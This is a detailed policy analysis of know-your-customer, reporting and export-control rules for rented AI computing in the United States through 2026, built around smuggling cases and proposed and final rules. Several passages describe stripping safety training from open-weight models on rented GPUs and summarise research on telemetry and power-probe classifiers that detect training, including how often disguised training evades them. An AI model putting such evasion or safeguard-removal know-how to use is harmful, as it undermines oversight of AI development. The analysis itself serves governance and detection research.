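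The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people with sending servers to China without licences. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 and supplied papers presenting itself as the end user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks of spring 2025. The manufacturer, which news reports take to be Super Micro, inspected the buyer's warehouse that August. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had filled it with thousands of non-working replicas and later tried to mislead a Commerce Department inspector the same way.

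Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors called a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The published evidence includes warehouse camera footage and encrypted messages among the participants. The buyer's file named a real company that really had placed the orders, and two of the accused worked for the manufacturer, so some of the people who allegedly knew the true destination were on the seller's side of the customer check.

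The 20-minute check that Commerce had in mind for a new cloud customer would be very unlikely to find what two site inspections were supposed to find. The comparison is somewhat unfair for small rentals, because nobody would create a convincing company to rent one GPU for an evening. It applies more to large customers, who can afford to do so.

Under the 2024 proposal, which treated Americans and foreigners differently, a foreign user could also have rented through an American front company. In an indictment reported in November 2025, prosecutors alleged that two Americans and two Chinese nationals bought Nvidia GPUs for export to China through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never did any property business, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. A Florida company is a US person. If its beneficial owners were also American,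 the proposal would not have required a cloud provider to keep a file on it, whoever used the machines.

### An order that did not get through

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a case in which checks worked better. Two American businessmen and a Hong Kong national allegedly tried to buy 232 servers, worth about $62 million, for a company in Thailand. In January 2024 the manufacturer objected that the supposed buyer was not on the emails and that one of the people on them ran a Chinese company. The chip maker's staff were also suspicious. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. Three months later one of the Americans allegedly tried again, naming a different Thai company as the end user of 500 GPUs.

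A spokesperson for Nvidia cited the case as proof that its "due diligence process works well". The company had an interest in saying so, since another Super Micro case had embarrassed the industry a week earlier, but the facts largely support the claim. The checks stopped the sale because employees noticed that the story didn't make sense. They had correspondence to read and an order large enough to justify the time, whereas most small cloud accounts open without any correspondence.

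Stopping the order did not by itself lead to charges. In early 2024 an anonymous informant sent the Bureau of Industry and Security screenshots of the emails. In February 2026 officers at Newark airport took a phone from one of the men and found a group chat about the plan. One participant had told the others not to mention China. Arrests followed in March.

If the men had instead rented machines and stopped in January 2024, the proposal's two-year minimum retention period would have let the provider delete the file in January 2026, before the officers took the phone. Investigators with an early tip could have requested the file in time, but without one they might have been too late, even though the provider had complied with the rule.

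### What led to the culprits

In these cases, the name on the customer account does not seem to have exposed the culprits. The published evidence consists mostly of messages between people, an informant's screenshots, camera footage, and patterns that researchers could see from outside. These cases are weak evidence about how often customer records help, because prosecutors and companies publish what they need to support their claims and often don't disclose their methods. A hacker who rents a server under his own name may also plead guilty without attracting much press, so cases with elaborate concealment are likely to be over-represented among well-known ones.

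Investigators can start from even a misleading record. A front company has directors and a bank account, and the holder of a stolen account can report when the trouble began. But each step requires another request, perhaps in another country, and someone must consider the case serious enough to make it. Governments made such requests over $2.5 billion of servers and over scams that had cost Americans hundreds of millions of dollars. They are unlikely to give the same attention to an unexplained four-hour GPU rental with no victim and no known harm.

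### How far banking is a guide

Supporters of customer checks on computing often point to banks. Heim and colleagues cite the international standards against money laundering, and also airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some. Banks have long dealt with customers who use false fronts, so they have a duty to look for a company's beneficial owners, which Commerce borrowed for its proposal.

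Banking supports the claim that governments can make private companies do this work at scale, but it is weaker evidence that the work succeeds. The compliance spending estimate that Egan and Heim cite does not show how much laundering still takes place. Some criminals also avoid regulated banks. Krebs on Security reports that Suncity, a gambling group whose logo appeared on many of the sites Funnull hosted, allegedly built an underground banking system that laundered billions of dollars. Checks at licensed banks could not directly detect money moving through that system.

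Money is also easier to follow than a model. A launderer usually wants to spend the proceeds, which may mean moving them through several accounts, and each regulated bank records a sender, a recipient and an amount. Even if one account is in a false name, a later one may be in a real name. A bank can also freeze any money still in the account. A person who modifies a model on a rented machine needs only one account and can then download the model. No second company has to record receiving it, and the provider can't freeze the downloaded copy.

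Investigators can ask the bank who holds the card used to pay for the rental. This helps when the card belongs to the user, but if the card is stolen, the bank's record, like the provider's, does not identify the user.

### What imperfect checks can still do

Supporters of the checks can reasonably reply that the checks don't need to stop everybody, because many offenders are careless. The alleged member of Storm-2139 who let his name slip had kept up an alias for some time, and the men in the Thai case discussed concealment in a group chat. People who make such mistakes will sometimes give a real telephone number or log in from home, and a provider can give investigators those details only if it has kept them.

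Identity checks also raise the legal risk of hiding who is renting. A person can stay anonymous without breaking any law if the provider asks only for an email address, but if it asks for proof of identity, they may have to use forged papers or another person's account, which is likely to be a crime in itself and may leave a victim who complains. Some people who would have rented a machine out of curiosity or spite will be deterred. Others will move to a provider that asks for less, so the deterrent effect depends on how many providers apply the rule.

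The burden of opening accounts depends on how long someone needs the machine. Funnull had to replace its accounts every few weeks. A company that sold access to a modified model from rented GPUs would be in a similar position, and each new account would take money, effort and risk. Someone who only wants to modify a model once has to open an account only once. Richard Hummel of the network-security company NETSCOUT told Krebs on Security that attackers who lose an account simply open another, and that an hour's use can be enough to do the damage. He was talking about attacks on websites, but his point applies even more to modifying a model, which is finished when the file is saved.

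Many people who modify models have nothing to hide, such as researchers and hobbyists who publish the results under their own names, and they would give a provider their real identities. The records would therefore be most accurate for the people investigators have least reason to look for, and a provider could not tell from the rest of the file which customers had lied.

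## Reports of AI training runs and what a provider can see

Even an accurate customer file would not have shown what the customer did with the machine. Section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal would also have required American IaaS providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

### The contents of a report

The Department of Commerce used the term "covered transaction" for a deal that triggered a report. The term included any completed or proposed deal by or for a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. A deal could also become reportable after it began. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, then finds reason during training to believe that the model will be more capable than planned.

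The provider would have had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have had to file that report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could conflict, because a reseller that discovered a training run 40 days after the transaction could report to its supplier on time even though the supplier's own deadline had passed ten days earlier. The supplier would also have had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its foreign resellers complied, and suspend any that failed to correct a breach.

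In much of the report, the provider would have given the government information that otherwise stayed in the customer's file, from names and payment details to IP addresses. For the training run itself, Commerce wanted an estimate of the number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the customer's training practices, including the model of AI chip. It also wanted to know how the customer stored and protected the trained weights, and whether any security breach or insider incident in the past four years had exposed weights or source code. After reading a report, BIS could have asked for more information on anything that raised a national security concern.

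A provider could work out the chips and the approximate number of operations from its own billing, but it would have to ask the customer about security policies and past breaches. The form therefore depends on the provider and customer talking to each other, as they would over a contract for thousands of GPUs. The reporting deadline also suits long jobs. If a foreign company started a hundred-day training run, Commerce would have heard about it with some 85 days left, in time to act, but a customer who rented one GPU for four hours would have finished two weeks before the report was due.

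### Whether a small fine-tune counted

Commerce defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition set no minimum size, so it included fine-tuning on one GPU for a few hours. Whether a provider had to report a small fine-tune therefore depended on what Commerce meant by a large AI model.

The Commerce Department defined the covered models partly by borrowing the description of a "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Commerce added models with other "technical parameters of concern". In either case the model had to be capable of aiding malicious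 cyber activity, for which Commerce gave examples as broad as disinformation. The department would publish technical conditions in later interpretive rules, and any model that met them would be covered. The only condition it hinted at was a minimum amount of computing used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a developer builds a model from a very large body of data.

On a broad reading, a small fine-tune could have been reportable. Suppose a foreign customer rents a GPU and fine-tunes an open-weight model whose developer used more than the specified amount of computing. The fine-tuned model is built on the developer's pre-training, so the transaction has resulted in the training of a model that meets the condition, and nothing in the definition makes the size of the customer's own run relevant. The borrowed text also provides that a model qualifies even if its developer supplies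 it with safeguards against unsafe uses. A model that qualified with its safeguards would still qualify without them, so a provider would not have had to judge whether the customer had removed any.

The narrower reading is that training a large model means creating one. Commerce justified the reports by saying that foreign hackers could use large-scale computing infrastructure to train models that help with their attacks. All four of its examples involve companies that plan to create a model, and three of the examples refer to technical specifications or conditions that the planned model will or won't meet. The questions on the form also fit this reading better, since there is little reason to ask how a customer protects its weights when anyone can download a nearly identical file.

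Commerce probably intended the narrow reading, although its wording is closer to the broad one. A cautious provider facing IEEPA penalties might have reported small fine-tunes that it knew about, most of them by ordinary firms adapting a model to their business. Commerce had invited comments on the definition, and it could have removed the doubt with one sentence in a final rule setting a minimum size for the customer's own run.

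Neither reading covered Americans acting on their own behalf. The duty also did not cover inference, because a finished model does not learn from data when it answers requests. A foreign customer could have fine-tuned a model at home and then run it on rented GPUs for a year without triggering a report. This is a large omission if the concern is misuse, because someone who removes a model's safeguards does no harm with it until they use it.

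### The 10²⁶ threshold

Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they rented the machines. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite this duty as a direct application of the idea that regulators can use the amount of computing as a trigger. The order also applied the figure to the cloud reports until Commerce set its technical conditions. A model would count if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and trained on a single-data-centre cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Commerce left both numbers out of its proposed definition and of section 7.308.

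At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a cluster of the specified capacity would need 100,000 chips. One chip running for four hours performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one seven-millionth of the threshold. If the threshold applied to the customer's own run, small fine-tunes fell far below it.

If the threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied to pre-training, whether it was met would have depended on which model the customer used. Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose safety training Lermen and colleagues undid for under $200, was big enough for the "tens of billions of parameters" test, but Meta had used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Some later open-weight models may have passed that figure, but a provider could not always have told which ones. It would first have had to know which model the customer had loaded, and developers don't always publish how much computing they used.

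Commerce does not appear to have published the technical conditions. The rule they were to interpret was still a proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had told the department to write the conditions. Providers therefore never learned whether the threshold would apply to the run or to the model, or whether it would stay at 10²⁶.

### When a provider would have known

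A provider had to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of one. Commerce took its definition from the export-control regulations, where knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The government can infer such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning others. A provider could not safely ignore a customer who had announced a plan to train a frontier model. But the definition did not by itself oblige a provider with no such evidence to search for it.

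Other parts of the draft implied that Commerce expected providers to do some searching. Unless exempted for its abuse-deterrence programme, each provider would have had to describe, in an annual certification, its procedures for identifying reportable transactions and its tools for detecting reportable training runs. Commerce also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model, so it had evidently not decided how much evidence was enough.

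In a large deal, the provider would learn about a planned training run from the sale itself. Egan and Heim note that an order large enough to train a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves negotiation with a sales team. The customer also has to ask in advance, because thousands of scarce GPUs must be available together on a fast network. Commerce gave another example, in which an American company invests in a foreign one partly through cloud credits and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a large model. A person who rents one GPU through a website reveals no such plans. The provider could ask about the purpose of every rental, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers would be hard to verify. To learn more, the provider would have to take measurements of the machine.

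### What the measurements contain

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia's GPU management software: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enter and leave the chip. A provider also knows how long the rental lasted and how much traffic crossed its network.

These measurements are most informative about large jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the scale and configuration of the hardware among the useful clues to what a customer is doing. Thousands of linked chips running near full power for weeks are very likely training a model, but one chip busy for four hours might be fine-tuning a model, processing a batch of requests or rendering a film.

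Network traffic adds a little evidence. A 140-gigabyte download at the start of a rental would match the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, but many other files are that large.

The customer may also control the software that takes the readings. On a bare-metal server, the customer runs the operating system, so a provider that wants dependable figures might have to measure the electricity going into the machine.

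### Telling training from other work

In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably develop ways to detect frontier training from billing records and basic technical data. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved how to classify customers' work without intruding on their privacy and how to deal with customers who disguise their work. Two experiments published in 2026 have answered part of this.

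Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres, with up to eight GPUs working together. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They took the nine readings once a second and gave them to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. It wrongly labelled other work as training 3.06 percent of the time, so a provider with more accounts would get more false alarms.

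The method works because training requires more computation than inference for the same amount of text. Inference passes the data through the model once, while training adds a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy for each piece of text, and that nobody can remove the difference without giving up the training. Their runs included small fine-tuning jobs, so the result is not limited to frontier-scale training.

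The paper also tests whether the classifier can recognise training that someone has tried to disguise. On eight-GPU machines it caught at least 99.6 percent of such runs. On single GPUs it missed about 6 percent on average, and against the hardest disguises, which exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, it caught between 43 and 87 percent when the particular disguise was new to it. The paper describes the single-GPU case as much less important, which is true for verifying a treaty on frontier models, but people usually remove safeguards on single GPUs.

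In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second, because an operator could falsify the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of work. Using these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

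Some of the researchers' training runs used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by changing only a small set of parameters. This closely resembles what a person modifying an open-weight model would do. It also leaves a shorter trace, and a disguised version of it was the hardest to detect. A classifier not trained on that disguise detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, which rose to at least 98 percent when the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip.

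These are laboratory results on one GPU. The researchers made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A five-second sample of a real job might miss one, though a provider could sample for longer. The probe also needs physical access to the hardware. A cloud company has that access, but it would have to install and maintain extra equipment on the machines it rents out.

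*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could come to resemble each other as systems change, and that classifying a workload as one or the other works only while their computational patterns remain distinct.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a GPU is training a model, not why. Finer tools exist, but they greatly increase running time. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy and adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. To tell harmful fine-tuning from ordinary fine-tuning, a provider would need to know what data the customer was using. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

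### Hosted fine-tuning services

A hosted fine-tuning service can see both the training data and the resulting model, because the customer chooses a model and uploads examples, and the service does the training with its own software. It can examine the examples before training starts. It can also send the model a standard set of harmful requests before and after training and compare how often each version refuses. The second check is more direct because it tests whether the new model still refuses. The service can see how people use the model if it continues to host it, but if it lets the customer download the weights, it can't see what happens to that copy, much like a developer after an open release.

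| What the provider can learn | Rented GPU | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip and hours used | Yes, from billing | Yes |
| Whether the job is training | Often, from power and other readings | Yes, the customer ordered it |
| Which model the customer started from | Not without looking inside the machine | Yes |
| The training examples | Not without looking inside the machine | Yes, if its terms allow |
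| Whether the new model still refuses harmful requests | No | Yes, if it tests the model |
| What people later ask the model | No | Only while the service hosts it |

The proposal is unclear about whether companies that sell hosted fine-tuning would have had to report. The rule text places the duty on IaaS providers, and hosted fine-tuning seems to fall outside the definition of IaaS. Yet in two of Commerce's examples of reportable deals, an American company trains a model for a foreign client, as a hosted service does. In one of them, the equipment is in someone else's building, and Commerce makes the company doing the training responsible for the report. A large cloud company that rents out machines and also sells hosted fine-tuning would have been an IaaS provider, but a company that sells only fine-tuning might not have been.

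The broad reading of "large AI model" would have had the most effect on hosted fine-tuning services. A hosted service loads the model itself, so it would always have known when a customer was fine-tuning a covered model, while a company renting out bare GPUs would rarely have known. The hosted service would have had to report every foreign customer who fine-tuned such a model, whatever the purpose. The report form had no place for the content of the training examples, which was the most useful information the service had.

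Heim and colleagues leave services that offer ready-made models out of their scheme, but add that the same kinds of oversight could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. For small modifications of open-weight models, these services look like the more promising place to start, provided that customers keep using them once they know about the checks.

### Encryption and promises of confidentiality

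Cloud companies use privacy as a selling point. Egan and Heim attribute providers' limited view of their customers' work partly to the confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts. They expect industry to react strongly to any rule that weakened this privacy, and cite the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI as an example of the tension between security and privacy.

Some providers go further with confidential computing, which prevents them from reading a customer's data even while the machine is processing them. The provider would still know how many chip-hours it had sold and could measure the power used. It could therefore estimate the amount of computing and perhaps recognise training, but it could not identify the model or the data. Commerce did not explain whether a provider that offered such a service was deliberately avoiding facts. It probably was not, if it offered the service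 to everyone for ordinary commercial reasons.

Measuring the hardware also carries privacy risks. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as content-agnostic, which seems fair at one sample a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies that used physical signals from hardware to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of a model. A provider that collected much finer measurements to recognise training might also collect information it had promised not to see.

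Confidential computing may also help a regulator. Heim and colleagues and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* both suggest that customers could use it to prove particular facts about their work without revealing code or data, though Heim and colleagues say this needs more research. It would suit a frontier developer that wants to show it has followed the rules. A person removing safeguards has no reason to offer proof, so a provider would have to demand it from every small customer, including those renting a GPU for an afternoon.

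### Schemes designed for a few frontier developers

The two best-known proposals for customer checks on AI computing were not meant to find people who modify open-weight models on small budgets. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, at least 250,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent. Heim and colleagues also had in mind customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

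Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a running total of each customer's operations. Warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would prompt the provider to begin its checks, and the provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing them. The checks would include proof of incorporation, lists of directors, the owners' dates of birth and government identification numbers, a statement of purpose, and continued monitoring for use that doesn't match that purpose. Providers would also share information to catch customers who split a large project among several providers, though antitrust law might limit this.

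The threshold is workable because few customers should fall near it. Egan and Heim expect nearly all customers either to use far less computing than the threshold or to exceed it from the outset, so a provider would seldom have to decide a doubtful case. Customers are not divided this clearly at low levels of use. A threshold low enough to include one GPU for four hours would cover almost everyone who rents a modern GPU for an afternoon, and providers would have to ask even students for company information such as lists of directors. This illustrates Egan and Heim's objection that a low threshold would collect too much information to be useful.

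They also proposed reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. That would not solve the problem of open weights, because a threshold works as a measure of risk only when a customer has to buy a great deal of computing to obtain a capable model. A person who downloads the weights benefits from computing that the developer paid for, and their rental record shows only the small amount they added.

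Heim and colleagues proposed wider responsibilities for providers. Providers would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers claim, and in some cases enforce the rules by refusing or ending service. Heim and colleagues also wanted to extend the reporting scheme to American customers, whom the 2024 proposal left out, but only at frontier scale. They acknowledged that providers still needed classification methods that resist evasion, and that customers might move to countries with weaker rules unless governments acted together.

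Egan and Heim noted that President Trump's 2021 order already covered all IaaS, and they suggested a tiered system with light identity checks for all customers and thorough ones above the frontier threshold. A person fine-tuning an open-weight model on one GPU would get the light check, which would give the provider a name but no information about the model. For malicious people who use less advanced models, Egan and Heim pointed to other measures, such as cooperation between government and industry against cyber attacks and intelligence work on people already under suspicion.

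## What became of the proposal and which rules apply at the end of 2026

When President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, American law required neither the light check nor the thorough one that Egan and Heim suggested. Commerce had not finalized its 2024 proposal, so the proposal was not binding. That day Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the reports on AI training runs. The revocation did not affect his own order of January 2021, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with customer identification alone under that original authority.

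It is less clear whether Commerce still means to complete the proposal. The department would normally publish its plans in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations, where the proposal is number 0694-AJ35. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026, numbered 0694-AK50, partly overlaps with the proposal but does not complete it. That rule amends the export control regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than on IEEPA. It also cancels another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and its summary of the changes does not mention the 2024 proposal. Agencies can leave proposals pending for years, so the omission doesn't mean that Commerce has withdrawn this one. Providers don't have to keep files under the proposal unless Commerce completes it.

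### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

BIS had meanwhile been addressing rented computing power through export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it has tightened the controls "in fits and starts". A rule of October 2023 extended them to chips bound for other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies then could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared able to rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

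BIS's own advice supported that reading. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The user sends in work and gets results back, while the chip stays in place.

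In its last week, the Biden administration tried to close the gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", in the words of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This control affected cloud companies because BIS would in some cases have presumed that a foreign customer who trained such a model on rented American machines was going to take the weights abroad. It did not apply to open-weight models, so the rule gave providers no reason to keep a record of a customer who modified one on a rented GPU.

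In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In guidance issued at the same time, BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence to ship chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would use them to train AI models for Chinese firms and that the models would serve military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The guidance did not require cloud companies to keep any particular record.

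BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a more specific duty in January 2026, when it relaxed the policy on licences for certain chips going to China and Macau. One condition is that the company in China or Macau receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties, such as those the export regulations already bar, from using them remotely. That company will therefore hold any customer records, and an American investigator would have trouble obtaining them. The company might check a customer renting one GPU against a list of barred names, but the condition does not specify what the company must record about customers who pass.

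### The November 2026 rule

BIS added remote access to the export regulations through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. It took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19, 2026, and binds companies while BIS collects comments. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually attribute their regulations to others, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule.

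The text uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" throughout in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", a change that a footnote attributes to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the AI chips that BIS already controlled, and the new name does not limit the rule to systems that outperform people.

The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are destined for a data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed destinations. The list has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran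 and North Korea. The same requirement applies to anyone who re-exports the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country.

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's capacity. It is usually the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would have the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. An aggregate TPP of 12 million is about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the H100's capacity, so roughly 300 of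 them would reach the same total.

TPP measures how fast the hardware is, whereas the 10²⁶ figure in Biden's order measured how much computing a customer had done with it. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week would be over the new limit, and one that rented 100 for five years would be under it, though the second would do far more computing. The new limit is also much lower. Biden's order was concerned with clusters of about 100,000 chips, more than 130 times the new limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. BIS set that allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for any one recipient. The comparison is loose, since the allowance limited what a buyer could receive and the new threshold limits what Chinese and other restricted companies can use. One GPU is about 0.13 percent of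 the new threshold.

The rule covers running models as well as training them, because it applies to access to the chips. BIS justified it by the danger of restricted companies "training or running" advanced models. The rule would cover a Chinese company that used a thousand rented H100s in Singapore only to answer its customers' questions with an open-weight model. The 2024 proposal would not have covered this use, because its reports on AI were limited to training. The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media. The supplier has to file a report with BIS to use the exception, and systems that generate new content do not qualify.

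### Whose customers count

The 2024 proposal's test was whether a customer was foreign, while section 744.24's test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would have counted as a US person under the proposal but is now a restricted customer, and a Brazilian company would have been a foreign customer but is not restricted. An individual has no headquarters, so a hobbyist in Shanghai renting for himself appears to fall outside the main test.

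The law firms describe the group slightly differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes entities located in a restricted country and those that individuals there own or control. BIS's own summary is narrower and refers to headquarters. The difference probably comes from the rule's customer-check provisions, which direct companies to look for ownership or control by anyone located in a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets those provisions as widening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

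The rule also applies when someone else does the computing for a restricted company. BIS's preamble covers a data centre whose customer is not restricted but trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), expects operators to need information about their customers' customers, and to rewrite contracts to get it. If a German software firm rents a large cluster in Frankfurt to run a model for a retailer in Shanghai, the Frankfurt data centre would have to find out about the retailer. Presumably only the capacity used for the retailer should count towards the 12 million, but the German firm might not know how much that is on a given day.

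An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings, because Section 744.24 adds up access across "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, and large cloud companies build their networks to do this. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from those that serve everyone else, which would at least make access easier to count.

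Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not make clear whether operators must add together the GPUs rented by separate restricted customers. If each customer counts separately, an operator can ignore any that rents only a handful of GPUs. If they all count together, 760 unrelated Chinese companies renting one H100 each at once would put the operator over the limit, so it would have to know who owns even its smallest customers.

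The rule also has a geographic limit. It applies to chips that go abroad or that change hands or uses there, and BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centres. When a Chinese company remotely rents a GPU in Virginia, no chip is exported, so section 744.24 does not appear to cover the rental, though American sanctions may bar particular customers. The 2024 proposal would have covered it. The November rule largely regulates rentals that the proposal left out, such as those from data centres run by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

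### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

Holland & Knight quote a note to section 744.24 that requires companies exporting chips to a data centre to obtain, and be able to provide, "sufficient information" about its know-your-customer (KYC) checks. This includes whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects companies to keep records of these checks. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping.

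The 2024 proposal did not plainly oblige a provider to look for evidence of a large training run. The presumption in the November rule treats a supplier without information as if it knew the worst. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. Jones Day describes this as a duty to notify even when the original sale needs no licence.

The resulting file may still contain little about any individual customer. It is meant to show whether restricted companies are behind the data centre's customers, but neither law firm describes a list of items like the one in the 2024 proposal, and "sufficient" is open to interpretation. A supplier might be satisfied with a description of the data centre's procedures and a signed statement about its larger customers. The export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years, longer than the proposal's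 two, but a record of procedures does not identify individual customers.

Suppose a student from Jakarta rents one H100 for an evening from a data centre in Singapore. To keep buying chips, the operator has to be able to say whether any of its customers belong to restricted companies. The simplest way to handle small customers is to have them declare at sign-up that they do not, so the student ticks a box. For an investigator a year later, that declaration would add almost nothing to the email address and payment record the operator already had. If the customer were a company from Guangzhou wanting 2,000 GPUs, the operator would have good reason to examine its registration papers and shareholders.

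Some data centre operators may avoid the rule by refusing restricted companies or by keeping those companies' combined use well under the threshold. Either approach would serve BIS's purpose of denying them computing power but would produce little record. Customers who are turned away may also go to a data centre that does not use American chips or does not ask who they are.

The rule's second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, each report names the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, and gives the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore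 learn where many of the chips in these countries are. But the reports cover sales of hardware, and the people who later rent it by the hour are not parties to those sales.

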